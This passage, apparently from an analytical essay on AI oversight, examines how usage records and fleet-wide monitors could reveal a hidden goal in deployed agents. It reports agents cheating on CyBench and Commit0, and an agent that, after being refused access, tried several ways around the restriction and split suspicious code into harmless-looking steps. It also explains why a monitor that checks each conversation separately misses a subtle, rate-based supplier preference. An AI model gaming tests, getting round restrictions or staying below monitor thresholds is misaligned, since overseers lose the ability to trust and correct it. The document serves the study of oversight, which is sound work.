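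| A flaw in training | Among unrelated customers, in situations that resemble parts of the training | Clearer instructions, or further training on those situations |
| The model's own goal | Among unrelated customers, wherever the behaviour serves the goal | Removing the benefit to the goal |

If a pattern appears among many customers with nothing in common, splitting the records by customer, instructions and model version can rule out a person's aim as its cause fairly well. The split also saves data.

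Searching many customers' records is much worse at distinguishing a flaw in training from a goal, because both belong to the model and can appear in every customer's records. Telling them apart requires cases where the two lead to different choices, such as the replay in which the usual supplier has closed and its owner runs a new service.

Most of the published findings are about people. The split-up tasks and the espionage campaign reflect what users wanted. The answers in the Terminal-Bench files came from the people or software that set up the agent.

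The cheating on CyBench and Commit0 looks more like a flaw in training, since whoever ran the tests presumably wanted honest scores. Training that rewards finished tasks can teach a model to finish them by any available means. OpenAI's internal cases look similar. IT Brief UK reports that in one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction and split suspicious code into small steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but didn't stop them, which suggests that both the instructions and the model's training contributed.

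A strong drive to finish tasks explains a model's actions in each run by the task in that run, although one could call that drive a goal of the model's own. A hidden goal that lasts from one run to the next would make actions in unrelated tasks serve the same end, even though none of those tasks called for it. OpenAI reported in March that it had seen no sign of motives beyond the assigned task, such as self-preservation. The other results from deployed systems described here don't show a model pursuing such a hidden goal either.

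This is only weak evidence that models have no such goals, because these searches were poorly suited to finding them. OpenAI's monitor covers a whole fleet of agents but checks each conversation separately. The assistant that picks its favoured supplier 60% of the time could undergo tens of millions of these checks without triggering an alert.

A small witness set wouldn't expose a hidden preference for one supplier either, because a reviewer could also find six runs in which an honest assistant chose that supplier. The evidence is how often the assistant chooses it. Hodoscope's comparisons between groups come closer to measuring that rate, but Zhong and colleagues used them to find cheating that a reviewer could recognise from a single action.

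### Records that nobody can search

Protecting users' privacy can remove details that an investigator needs. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, Clio keeps only general patterns and leaves out private details, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. A goal that shows in one conversation in 10,000 may not appear among those patterns. Keeping more detail, however, can put privacy at risk. Stein and colleagues warn that someone could use collections like these to work out which requests came from the same person, and so identify users.

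Outside researchers have access to even fewer records. Anthropic says the 2026 pilot of Anthropic Insights excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who used Claude through its API. For coding, it included only consumers who had agreed to let the company train on their data. If an assistant steered companies towards a supplier, much of the evidence would be in the excluded records. *Clio* points out that developers also have commercial reasons to withhold data, because competitors could learn about a developer's customers from usage records.

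OpenAI has agreed not to retain certain customers' data, so nobody can search those records later with a better idea of what to look for. Its monitor for Astra still checks these customers' agents as they work, but the company can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some requests through OpenAI's programming interface also carry nothing that links them to one another, so the monitor can't put the separate steps together into an episode.

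When a developer releases a model for download, copies run on other people's computers and the developer receives no records of what they do. Anyone can run their own copies under conditions they choose, which makes such models convenient for experiments, but these experiments won't show what the other copies are doing or whether someone has retrained them.

Even complete records take a long time to review. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of Astra's tasks received a flag at grade 1 or 2, and 0.063% at grade 3 or above. At those rates, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags and 1.4 million minor ones. At ten minutes per flag, the serious flags would take roughly 1,000 hours to read and the minor ones more than 200,000. A company would probably read the serious flags and leave the rest to software, but a subtle preference for one supplier would be more likely to receive a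 minor flag or none.
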